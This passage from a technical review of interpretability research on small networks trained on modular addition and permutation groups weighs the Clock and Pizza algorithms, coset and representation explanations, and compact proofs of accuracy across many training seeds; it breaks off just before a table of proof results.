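The accompanying text calls the distance between the two kinds of transformer small and describes them as "very close to each other under all metrics", but the paper's own labels class the gap in gradient symmetricity as "very strong" and the gap in distance irrelevance as "moderate". When the team repeated the comparison with the averages alone, the labels changed to "extremely strong" and "strong", even though the distances barely moved, to 0.773 and 0.211. "Small" is defensible as a relative judgement, because the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than any other pair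 on both scores. However, their distance in gradient symmetricity is more than half the maximum possible, which is a lot to call small.

The maximum mean discrepancy is also a poor measure of how far apart two sets of scores are numerically. A network that adds its input vectors has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1 on every triple, because its logits depend only on the sum. If every constant-attention network scored 0.99, the two groups would never overlap and their distance could approach the maximum, even though the scores differed by only 0.01. A similar effect may explain why the adding networks are further from the constant-attention networks than from the ordinary-attention ones in the table, while the text describes constant attention as closer. The re-test does not report how many networks of each kind fall on the wrong side of 0.6 or 98%, an error rate that would be more useful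 to a researcher who wants to use the scores.

The re-test's training settings also complicate the comparison. The team used three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay for ordinary attention as for constant attention, so any gap between the two groups, or the lack of one, may partly reflect these settings. The team also reports no filter for circular embeddings like the one Zhong and colleagues used. Zhong and colleagues' plots became noisier when they included the networks that had failed that filter.

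### Architecture and algorithm

The overlap shows that neither score reliably identifies a network's architecture. This matters little, because anyone who has the network can look up its architecture. Researchers want the scores to identify the algorithm a network has learned. The overlap doesn't show that the scores fail at this unless all networks with the same architecture learn the same algorithm.

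Zhong and colleagues never claimed that a network's architecture determines which algorithm it learns. The ordinary-attention network of width 1,024 that they classed as a Pizza had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, close to Model A's scores. If some ordinary-attention networks are Pizzas, even a perfect test of the algorithm would give them the same result as constant-attention networks, so the two architectures' results would overlap. The re-test is compatible with this explanation, and also with the paper's main thesis that both architectures implement a single algorithm. If that thesis is right, the scores measure only differences of degree and can't identify which algorithm a network learned.

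Constant-attention networks with Clock-like scores would be stronger evidence against the scores, since constant attention cannot multiply the inputs. This could plausibly happen because companion terms can make a Pizza's logits resemble a Clock's, as they did in the main network studied by Yip and colleagues. They also found such companions across seeds. In the 151 networks they trained, the second-strongest frequency was double the main one in about 84% of neurons.

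A companion term can raise a Pizza's distance irrelevance, q, enough for the network to count as a Clock. For example, a Pizza with one circle scores 0.17, like Model A, if its correct logits have enough random variation. A companion term best cancels the dependence on a − b when it is 0.42 times as strong as the main term. Adding one of that strength leaves the random variation unchanged but reduces the overall spread of the correct logits from 0.31 to 0.09. This raises q to 0.61, which is above the cut-off, although the network still averages its inputs and its gradient symmetricity is still close to 1.

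Yip and colleagues did not measure distance irrelevance, so we do not know whether any of their networks crossed the line between Clock and Pizza on that score. The example still suggests one reason the re-test found so much overlap. The strong weight decay that Zhong and colleagues used may have made the doubled frequencies negligible, but the re-test used very weak weight decay, especially for constant attention. If the doubled frequencies survived there, they would have raised the constant-attention networks' distance irrelevance without any change of algorithm. Nobody has tested this, but deleting the doubled frequencies and recomputing the score would be an easy check.

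To test whether the scores identify the algorithm, researchers need labels that don't depend on the scores. Circle isolation could supply some by showing whether accuracy collapses at the differences where a Pizza should fail. The weights could also supply labels, because each neuron's output phase in a Pizza should be twice its input phase. Yip and colleagues checked this relation in the 100 networks whose input and output frequencies matched throughout, and it held closely for every main frequency in 78 of them. Scoring these networks would show how often the two scores agree with the weights, at least for constant attention.

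Networks that join their inputs pose a different problem because they can score like Clocks without clearly being Clocks. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles of one such network, its correct logits formed a pattern similar to Model B's but not the same, and they left its algorithm for future work. A cut-off with only two categories classifies such a network as a Clock.

The most recent use of distance irrelevance was on networks of this type, by Sager and colleagues, who were checking whether different training methods lead to different algorithms. They adopted the 0.6 cut-off although their networks had a different design and modulus (31). These differences hardly matter for ruling out Pizzas, because every seed of their main training methods scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far above any proposed cut-off. But random correct logits would score about 0.98 with this modulus, so the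 scores are only weak evidence of what the networks do instead.

Besides computing the score, they fitted the complete logits with the Clock formula and measured how much the fit improved when they added the Pizza formula. The explained variance rose by 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, by 0.001 for random noise, and by at most 0.0012 for their trained networks. This is better evidence than the score that none of the networks was a Pizza, because it uses every logit and has reference values for both a positive and a negative result. In a further set of networks trained with ten other methods, distance irrelevance was again above 0.97 for all of them, but the Clock formula explained only 42 to 68% of the variance in the logits.

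## Are Clock and Pizza really two algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues presented the Clock and the Pizza as "qualitatively different algorithms". In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue instead that networks with constant attention, ordinary attention and no attention all follow one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by largely the same researchers, claims more specifically that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same geometric shapes inside the network, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Much of the disagreement arises because Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on outputs and gradients, while the later group studied what the first layer of neurons receives.

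### The simple neuron

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if the value it receives before the ReLU is, up to scale,

cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR)

Here θa = wa and θb = wb are the angles of the two inputs, and φL and φR are the neuron's phases for them. The formula adds a wave in a to a wave in b and never multiplies them.

On a clock face, a neuron with both phases at 150° receives cos 390° + cos 330° = 1.73 for 8 + 6, close to the maximum of 2. For 1 + 7 it receives cos 180° + cos 360° = 0. Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their waves cancel in every neuron with equal phases, which is the Pizza's blind spot. But a neuron with φL = 330° and φR = 150° receives cos 360° + cos 360° = 2 for 1 + 7, so neurons with unequal phases can respond to pairs in the blind spot without any multiplication.

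The output weights of a simple neuron favour the answer at the angle −(φL + φR). For the neuron with equal phases, this angle is −300°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. For the other neuron it is −480°, or 240°, the position of 8. Each neuron therefore favours the right answer to the sum that activates it.

To test the model, McCracken and colleagues fitted the formula to the first-layer neurons of trained networks and replaced the neurons' values with the fitted ones. They did this for networks without attention and for both kinds of transformer, over a grid of ten learning rates and a wide range of weight decays. They used ten seeds for each setting, and a setting passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. Even under this strict rule, a large share of the settings passed.

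The simple formula also has limits in deeper and narrower networks. In transformers with more than one layer, describing many of the neurons after the first layer also required a wave in a + b, the kind of product term the Clock uses. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 one-layer networks of each design at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and the formula fitted better as the networks got wider. Secondary frequencies were more common at 512 neurons, the width of Models A and B.

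### Why the phases produce a disc or a torus

A network typically has dozens of neurons for each frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* treats all neurons with the same frequency as one cluster, and its main theorem gives the number of independent quantities each cluster holds.

The proof uses the identity cos(θa + φ) = cos φ · cos θa − sin φ · sin θa. Every simple neuron is therefore a weighted sum of cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb, with weights that depend only on the phases.

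If φL = φR in every neuron, the two cosines have the same weight, and so do the two sines. The cluster then depends only on cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The cluster therefore has rank 2, and plotting the two sums for all input pairs fills a flat disc.

If φL and φR vary independently, the four numbers stay separate and the cluster has rank 4. Two of the numbers place a on a circle, the other two place b on a second circle, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the matching coordinates of the two circles projects the torus onto the disc, which is why the team treats the two shapes as members of one family.

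The theorem rules out a Clock by assumption. If attention had already multiplied the inputs, as in a Clock, each neuron would receive a wave in a + b, and all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a ring. But the theorem assumes simple neurons, which never multiply the inputs. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well simple neurons describe trained networks with ordinary attention, which is an empirical question.

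The two cases are also extremes. If the phases in a trained network are nearly equal, its cluster technically has rank 4 but lies very close to a disc.

### What the trained networks contain

The team checked the original Models A and B published by Zhong and colleagues. They took one cluster from each (frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B) and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the values vary most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, as they did in a network that adds its input vectors. In a network that joins its input vectors end to end, four directions accounted for about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

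The 99% is also consistent with a Clock, whose ring would need only two directions, but the shape of Model B's points rules a Clock out, because they formed a disc. On a clock face, 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all equal 8, so a Clock would put them on a single point. In a Pizza's disc, the midpoints of these pairs lie along a line, at distances of 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 from the centre. Model B's neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, as in a Pizza. This is the group's most striking result, because Model B was the standard example of a Clock, but it covers only one cluster in one trained instance.

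To cover more seeds, the team measured phases in a large set of one-layer networks. They recorded the input pair that activates each neuron most, and relabelled the inputs so that every neuron had frequency 1, which makes the positions comparable. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b, so the peak's distance from that diagonal shows how much the phases differ. As a second estimate, they used the centre of mass of each neuron's activity. The main text describes 703 networks across four designs, but according to the appendix, the team trained 703 of each design, which would make 2,812.

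In adding networks, the peaks lay on the diagonal. In both kinds of transformer, they clustered near it, with somewhat more spread under ordinary attention. In joining networks, they scattered widely. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two kinds of transformer was 0.034 for the peaks and 0.021 for the centres of mass, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.024 and 0.018. The discrepancy between either kind of transformer and the joining networks was 0.17 to 0.21.

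The two kinds of transformer are therefore close on this measure, but not the same. Permutation tests, which shuffle neurons between two groups to see how large a distance chance would produce, gave p = 0.0084 for the centres of mass and a value near zero for the peaks. These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treated neurons as independent samples although many came from the same network. The two kinds of transformer also had different learning rates and weight decays, which could have created or hidden some of the difference.

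Pooling the neurons also hides how much the seeds differ. A neuron that receives a wave in a + b has equal peaks along a line, so its recorded peak could lie far from the diagonal. If one seed in twenty produced a network full of such neurons, the pooled distribution would show only a little extra spread, which is roughly what the team found under ordinary attention. Counting networks instead of neurons would show whether some seeds produce such networks.

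The paper is also inconsistent about how closely the transformers resemble adding networks. Its main text describes all three designs as nearly the same, but an appendix says both kinds of transformer are "far from vector addition". Measured by how far the neurons' peaks lay from the diagonal, the discrepancy between adding networks and constant-attention transformers was 0.30, compared with 0.07 between the two kinds of transformer. Using the neurons' centres of mass instead, the discrepancies were 0.77 and 0.05.

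Topology gives a coarser comparison. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, its loops and its enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a ring has (1, 1, 0) and a torus has (1, 2, 1). The team estimated them for clusters in networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. In the first layer, adding networks and both kinds of transformer mostly gave discs, and joining networks gave tori. From the second layer on, the adding networks and transformers gave either discs or rings, and transformers with ordinary attention gave fewer discs than those with constant attention.

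A Clock should give a ring in the first layer, so the discs are evidence against a Clock. But the method can miss a small hole, as it did in every apparent disc among the logits that the team checked by hand. Betti numbers also don't depend on where each input pair lies, so two networks can have the same Betti numbers but arrange the pairs differently.

### From the first layer to the logits

A disc in the first layer is only an intermediate step. Yip and colleagues found that, with constant attention, the ReLU layer then performs numerical integration, which works best if the neurons' phases cover the circle evenly. Input and output frequencies matched throughout in 100 of the 151 networks, and 54 of those 100 passed a test for roughly even spacing. The researchers also checked each frequency in the 100 networks separately, and in 295 of 358 cases (82%) all the integration errors they measured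 were below 10%. The account therefore fits most seeds, but not all.

Their integral also shows how the Pizza's logits relate to the Clock's, if we extend it to simple neurons with unequal phases. (The extension is a calculation from the published formulas. It assumes many equally strong neurons without bias terms, and is not a measurement.) For neurons whose phases differ by Δ = φL − φR, the logit is proportional to

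|cos((w(a − b) + Δ)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With Δ = 0, this is the Pizza's logit. If Δ takes every value equally often, the first factor averages to the same number for all pairs, which leaves the Clock's logit. The table shows the cases in between, where Δ varies evenly within a range.

| Range of Δ | Variance along two directions | Average factor, equal inputs | Average factor, opposite inputs |
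|---|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| −20° to 20° | 99% | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| −60° to 60° | 91% | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| −90° to 90° | 82% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| −180° to 180° | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Changing the phases can thus gradually turn Pizza-like logits into Clock-like ones, without multiplying the inputs. This favours the view that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm. It may also explain why joining networks, which have no attention and widely scattered phases, score like Clocks.

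### Why Model B still does not behave like a Pizza

The same calculation raises a problem for the one-algorithm view. More than 99% of the variance in Model B's cluster lay along two directions, so according to the table, its simple neurons should give opposite inputs less than a tenth of the support they give equal inputs. But when Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle of Model B, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. A network that used only the midpoint could not do this, because all opposite pairs have the same midpoint. Unless the cluster the later group examined is unrepresentative, something other than simple neurons must handle those pairs.

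Multiplication by attention is the obvious candidate. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that some first-layer neurons in transformers combine the simple formula with a wave in a + b at the same frequency, which is the quantity a Clock computes. Of the four networks whose activity the team mapped, only Model B showed traces of this wave. The team attributes them to a few neurons and describes attention as a weak non-linearity. But a component with a small share of the variance can still matter. For opposite inputs the simple part is zero, so even a weak wave in a + b would be the neurons' whole signal and could be enough to pick the right answer. Attention's output also reaches the logits through a connection that skips the neurons, and an analysis of the neurons' inputs would miss anything carried by that connection.

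In the replacement test by McCracken and colleagues, however, many networks with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy when all their first-layer neurons were simple, so these networks can answer correctly without the extra term. The term could still affect the margins, or the accuracy of a single circle, because the test left every frequency in place, and each frequency covers pairs on which another one fails. A more direct test would hold Model B's attention weights at their average values, so that attention could no longer multiply, and then repeat the circle isolation. If accuracy collapsed at particular values of a − b, the circle's accuracy there must have depended on the multiplication.

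The two sides also define their terms differently. Zhong and colleagues define a Pizza by the factor in its logits, so by their definition Model B is not one, whatever its first layer looks like. The later group says Zhong and colleagues claimed that networks learn "totally disparate and disjoint circuits", but this overstates what they wrote, since they describe the two algorithms as differing only in the middle step.

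### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues' broadest claim is about the network as a whole and is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that splits a problem with a large modulus into separate problems with smaller ones. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by one of the smaller moduli.

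A neuron can pick out an exact coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, all multiples of 6 sit at the same point on the circle. A prime modulus such as 67 rules this out. At the same frequency, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 sit next to each other, 5.4° apart, and the neuron's response changes gradually from one to the next. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset.

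In their proposed algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies, its neurons mark the approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the logits add up the results. The paper estimates how many frequencies the network needs for the right answer to stand out. If a network with modulus n draws m frequencies at random, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

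m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance of a lead of about 0.16m, this reduces to m > ln n, where ln n is 4.1 for a modulus of 59 and 4.7 for 113. The five networks of Nanda and colleagues, with modulus 113, used three to five frequencies. The match is encouraging but rough, because the derivation uses an approximation that the paper calls "quite bad" in some cases. In trained transformers of both kinds, and in trained networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew in line with the logarithm of the modulus, up to moduli in the thousands.

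The account may also extend to the networks with non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues set aside. McCracken and colleagues argue, from plots of individual networks, that embeddings form lines and looping curves when their main directions come from different frequencies. If this is true in general, most of the networks set aside use the same kind of waves as the others.

The account's weakness is that it fits too easily. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron that computes a wave is active on an approximate coset, because a wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points. In the example with modulus 67, that run can contain 33 of the 67 numbers. The paper has more specific evidence from modulus 66, where networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. But it also reports that networks often learned only one such frequency, together with others that had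 no exact coset, which means those networks were not carrying out the actual theorem.

### Same or different at which level?

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph. One program may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue, so their machine code differs, but both run the same algorithm. In the same way, they write, "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute a network's features. This claim is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues reported, but the later claim that the Clock does not occur in practice contradicts their results.

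In an appendix, they refer to three levels of analysis associated with the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out that solution. They place the approximate theorem at the first level. But people who ask whether two networks use different algorithms are usually asking about the second, how the networks solve the problem.

In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as parts of a single mechanism. They find Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both kinds of transformer, and Clock-like products in later layers and in the logits. But any network whose logits follow cos(w(a + b − c)) has such products in its logits, however it computes its answer.

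Some of the other similarities may also come from the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of why both the embeddings and the output weights form circles. In this theory, the output weights first spread evenly around a circle, and training then pulls the embeddings into the same plane. Weight decay favours this two-dimensional arrangement over one that separates the answers slightly better but needs many more dimensions. If the theory is right, finding these circles in two networks is weak evidence that the layers between the embeddings and the output weights do the same thing in both.

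Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two therefore depends on the level of description, so anyone who calls two networks "the same" or "different" needs to specify the level. The level also determines which tests of an explanation should carry over from one network to another.

| Level | Constant and ordinary attention compared | A test at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Accuracy on every sum |
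| Overall template | Same, and joining networks share it | Delete all frequencies except the network's own |
| First-layer shape | Nearly the same, but joining networks differ | Replace the neurons' inputs with functions of the midpoint |
| Terms inside neurons | Some neurons have a Clock-like term under ordinary attention | Hold the attention weights at their averages |
| Correct logits | Different in Models A and B | Measure how much a − b explains |

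Suppose a researcher develops an explanation on Model A, reads that the two kinds of transformer share one algorithm, and tests the explanation on Model B by fitting the Pizza formula to its logits. The fit could be poor even if the first-layer part of the explanation is right, because Model B can have the same disc and still produce different logits. If the researcher also deleted unused frequencies and got a good result, the whole explanation might still not transfer, since a Clock would pass that test too.

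## Does an explanation found in some networks hold for the rest?

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. Three teams in turn have given different explanations of how trained networks solve one of these tasks. The third team found that its explanation fitted about half of its 100 networks.

### Permutations, cosets and representations

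A group is a set with an associative rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element must change nothing, and every element must have an element that undoes it. The numbers in modular addition form a group. The permutations of five objects, which are the ways of rearranging them, form a group called S5 with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements.

For two permutations x and y, xy means applying y first and then x. If y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3, the object that starts in place 1 ends in place 3. In the opposite order it would end in place 2, so the order matters, unlike in addition. The network receives x and y and must output xy, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

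A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations leave object 5 where it is, and combining any two of these gives another of the 24. If we follow each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5, we get the 24 permutations that send object 5 to place 1, which form a coset of the subgroup. The subgroup has five such cosets, and they sort all 120 permutations by where object 5 ends up. If the extra permutation comes first instead, the cosets sort the permutations by which object ends up in place 5.

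A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The obvious choice is a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever an object moves from the column's place to the row's place. This representation splits into two independent parts, because rearranging five equal numbers changes nothing. Taking out that unchanging direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation, which cannot be split any further and is therefore irreducible. S5 has seven irreducible representations. One of them, the sign, is just a single number: +1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if it consists of an odd number. (In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation made of 2 × 2 rotation matrices.)

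### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using representations. In their account, the embeddings turn x and y into matrices, and a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies them to get the matrix of xy. The output weights then compare this with each candidate answer c by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for the permutation that first undoes c and then applies xy. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. If c is the right answer, all five objects stay in place and the trace is 4. For the closest wrong answers, three objects stay in place and the trace is 2.

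The main network had 128 neurons and used two representations, the sign and the standard. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrix. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' output that matched the standard matrix of xy, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that results from giving every answer equal probability.

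Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two representations, typically the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. A second four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but the number of dimensions did not reliably predict which ones the networks learned. The standard representation was more common than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other performs better for the same total size of weights.

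Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that each input's contribution to a neuron's value before the ReLU was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

Their example is a neuron that detects whether xy sends object 5 to place 1. It assigns places 1 to 5 the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the number of the place that x sends to place 1 and subtracts the number of the place where y sends object 5. If y sends object 5 to place 2 and x sends place 2 to place 1, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. The two numbers cancel only if the places match, so a total of zero means that xy sends object 5 to place 1. If the total is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the logits of every answer that sends object 5 to place 1. Together, such neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place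 can identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. By their measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons were concentrated on cosets to some degree. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the remaining two.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

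Stander and colleagues examined the four kinds of evidence for the representation account and found that most of it was equally consistent with an account based on cosets.

The match between logits and traces doesn't show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts shared cosets. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that xy and c send to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets counts exactly these objects, so it produces the same pattern of logits without multiplying any matrices. The ablations don't distinguish the two accounts either, because the same weights carry both the representations and the cosets. The embeddings concentrate on a few representations, but a function that is constant on suitable cosets does this too.

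The remaining evidence was more specific to representations, but Stander and colleagues could not replicate it. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings stored the representation matrices or that the neurons multiplied them.

They also reported observations that the representation account doesn't predict, such as the neurons' concentration on cosets. Neurons that concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that shared only a type of subgroup, such as the subgroups that keep object 1 or object 2 in place, the correlation was −0.2%, even though such neurons often use the same representation.

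Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering the networks in ways whose effects it predicted. For example, reversing the sign of both inputs should do no harm, because two numbers that cancel still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin the network's performance. All the predictions held, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that this was weak support by repeating the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. These networks cannot use a coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has only trivial subgroups.

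| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

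Each column averages 128 runs. The modulo 53 networks trained for fewer steps and start from a higher loss, but every intervention moves their loss in the same direction as in the other networks. Even the oddest prediction, that an absolute value would lower the loss, held in both. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them does not distinguish it from other algorithms. Few interpretability studies test their interventions on a network where the explanation has to be false, though doing so takes little work.

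### What both explanations left out

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts describe single neurons correctly but do not show how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the matrix multiplication in the ReLU layer as a black box. The coset account does not determine which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets, and it leaves out the bias, a constant that these networks add to each logit.

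Wu and colleagues found two further regularities. For the standard representation, these mean that each of the 25 combinations of object and place has at least one neuron, and that all these neurons assign the same five numbers to the places.

These two conditions guarantee the right answer if the five numbers are all different. A candidate answer c specifies where each of the five objects ends up, and each of these placements has its own neuron. For the right answer, all five neurons receive zero, so none of them lowers its logit. For a wrong answer, some neurons receive a non-zero total. Together, the neurons add each of the five numbers once and subtract it once, so the five totals sum to zero. At least one total is therefore positive, and that neuron fires and lowers the wrong answer's logit.

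The smallest reduction is also the same for every pair of permutations x and y. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the closest wrong answer always loses 2, so the network's lead is the same on all 14,400 inputs.

In the general version of this explanation, the five places become a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. The size of this set may explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. The standard representation needs 5 vectors and 25 combinations, while the other four-dimensional representation needs 10 vectors and 100 combinations. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 combinations, far more than the 128 neurons in these networks, which is consistent with it not being learned with any seed. Wu and colleagues report that the smaller a representation's set, the more often it was learned across Chughtai and colleagues'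 50 seeds. However, one of the five-dimensional representations needs 144 combinations, and some of those networks learned it. If they also had 128 neurons, they can't have had a neuron for every combination.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a compact proof, a method introduced by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a percentage that the accuracy cannot be below. For S5, it works in four steps:

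1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a lower limit on the idealised network's margin.
3. For each input, calculate an upper limit on how much of that margin the real network could lose because its weights differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss.

Suppose the idealised margin on some input is 10. If the differences in weights could reduce it by at most 7, the real network must answer correctly. If they could reduce it by as much as 12, the verifier counts the input as wrong, even though the real network may well get it right.

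The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, someone could submit an explanation stating that the network is always right, and the verifier would have to accept it. The third step prevents this by comparing the idealised network with the real weights. A false explanation usually produces an idealised network far from the real one, so few inputs pass and the guaranteed accuracy drops towards 0%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because it is true but useless.

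This requirement also makes it safe to keep the best of several attempts, which would inflate an ordinary score. Wu and colleagues extract the explanation from each network automatically, and one step, which sorts vectors into clusters, is fragile. They therefore ran the extraction several times on each network and kept the result with the highest bound. Every attempt gives a valid lower bound, so the highest one is valid too.

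The verifier saves time because the idealised network has the same margin on every input, so it only needs to be run once. For a group with n elements and a network with m neurons, brute force takes a number of steps proportional to mn³, while the verifier takes a number proportional to mn². Most of the verifier's steps go toward bounding the difference between the idealised network and the trained one.

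*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should shorten the calculation. Researchers can apply the same grading to any new network without assuming that an explanation transfers from one network to another. A separate program extracts a new version of the explanation from each network's weights, and the verifier checks that version against the same weights.

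### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 with the same training examples, so the choice of examples didn't cause the differences between them. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. With a sample of this size, that share could be off by about ten percentage points. The verifier took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

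The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound on accuracy. The verifier built from the coset account returned a bound of 0% in every experiment, including extra experiments on networks trained without the bias that the account ignores. For one example network, the new explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while the coset account guaranteed 0%.

The average bound over all 100 networks was 50.4%, but very few networks had a bound close to that. The bounds clustered near 100% and at 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many violated the explanation in one of two ways.

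In some networks, the neurons did not share the same numbers. The five totals for a wrong answer might then not add up to zero, and there is no guarantee that one of them is positive. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had found a worse solution. Although their numbers varied along only two directions, Wu and colleagues do not fully understand how these networks work.

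Other networks had no neuron for some combinations of object and place, so they might lack the neuron needed to rule out a particular wrong answer. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the neurons in Yip and colleagues' modular addition networks approximate an integral.

Of the 100 networks, 45 had one or both of these faults. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. Combining these averages shows that the faulty networks contributed almost nothing to the overall figure, and that all the bounds of 95% or more came from networks without a fault. The other ten fault-free networks had lower bounds. Their average is not published, but the other figures imply that it is between about 54% and 77%.

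| Number of networks | Does the explanation hold on inspection? | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Yes | At least 95% |
| 10 | Yes | Below 95%, about 54–77% on average |
| 45 | No | About 0% |

The ten networks in the middle row and the 45 in the bottom row have low bounds for different reasons. In the bottom row, the explanation is wrong about the network. In the middle row, inspection found no error in the explanation, and the most likely reason for the low bounds is that the real weights deviate slightly from the ideal and the verifier has to allow for the worst possible combination of deviations. Inspection was needed to tell the two cases apart because the bound is low in both.

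However, the agreement between inspection and bounds is weaker evidence than it seems. The verifier's shortcut depends on the neurons sharing their numbers, so the verifier checks for this, and a network that fails the check will get a poor bound. The inspection also came after the bounds, so it was not a blind test of them.

All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described. Their neurons concentrated on cosets, and each used a single representation. These descriptions were too vague to guarantee any accuracy. The new explanation is specific enough to do so, but it holds for only 55 of the networks. A researcher who studied only one of those 55 would have found a complete, well-supported explanation with about a 45% chance of failing on the next seed.

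How often the explanation fails also depends on the group. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of four objects, and the explanation failed for 48% of them. For A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects, it failed for 78%, mainly because combinations were missing. They had doubled the number of neurons and reduced the weight decay to prevent this, but the changes had little effect.

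### A task where the explanation transfers

Gross and colleagues had earlier applied compact proofs to a task on which networks differed far less. They trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no ReLU neurons, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation comes from studying one network, whose attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average over the 151 networks, raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, the head gives 41 about three quarters of its attention, and 41 gets the highest logit. Attention also depends slightly on a number's position in the sequence, but removing this dependence barely changed the average accuracy, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

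Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proofs based on this explanation and ran them on all the networks. The table shows four of the proofs, with rough operation counts. Its last column gives the mean and standard deviation over the 151 seeds.

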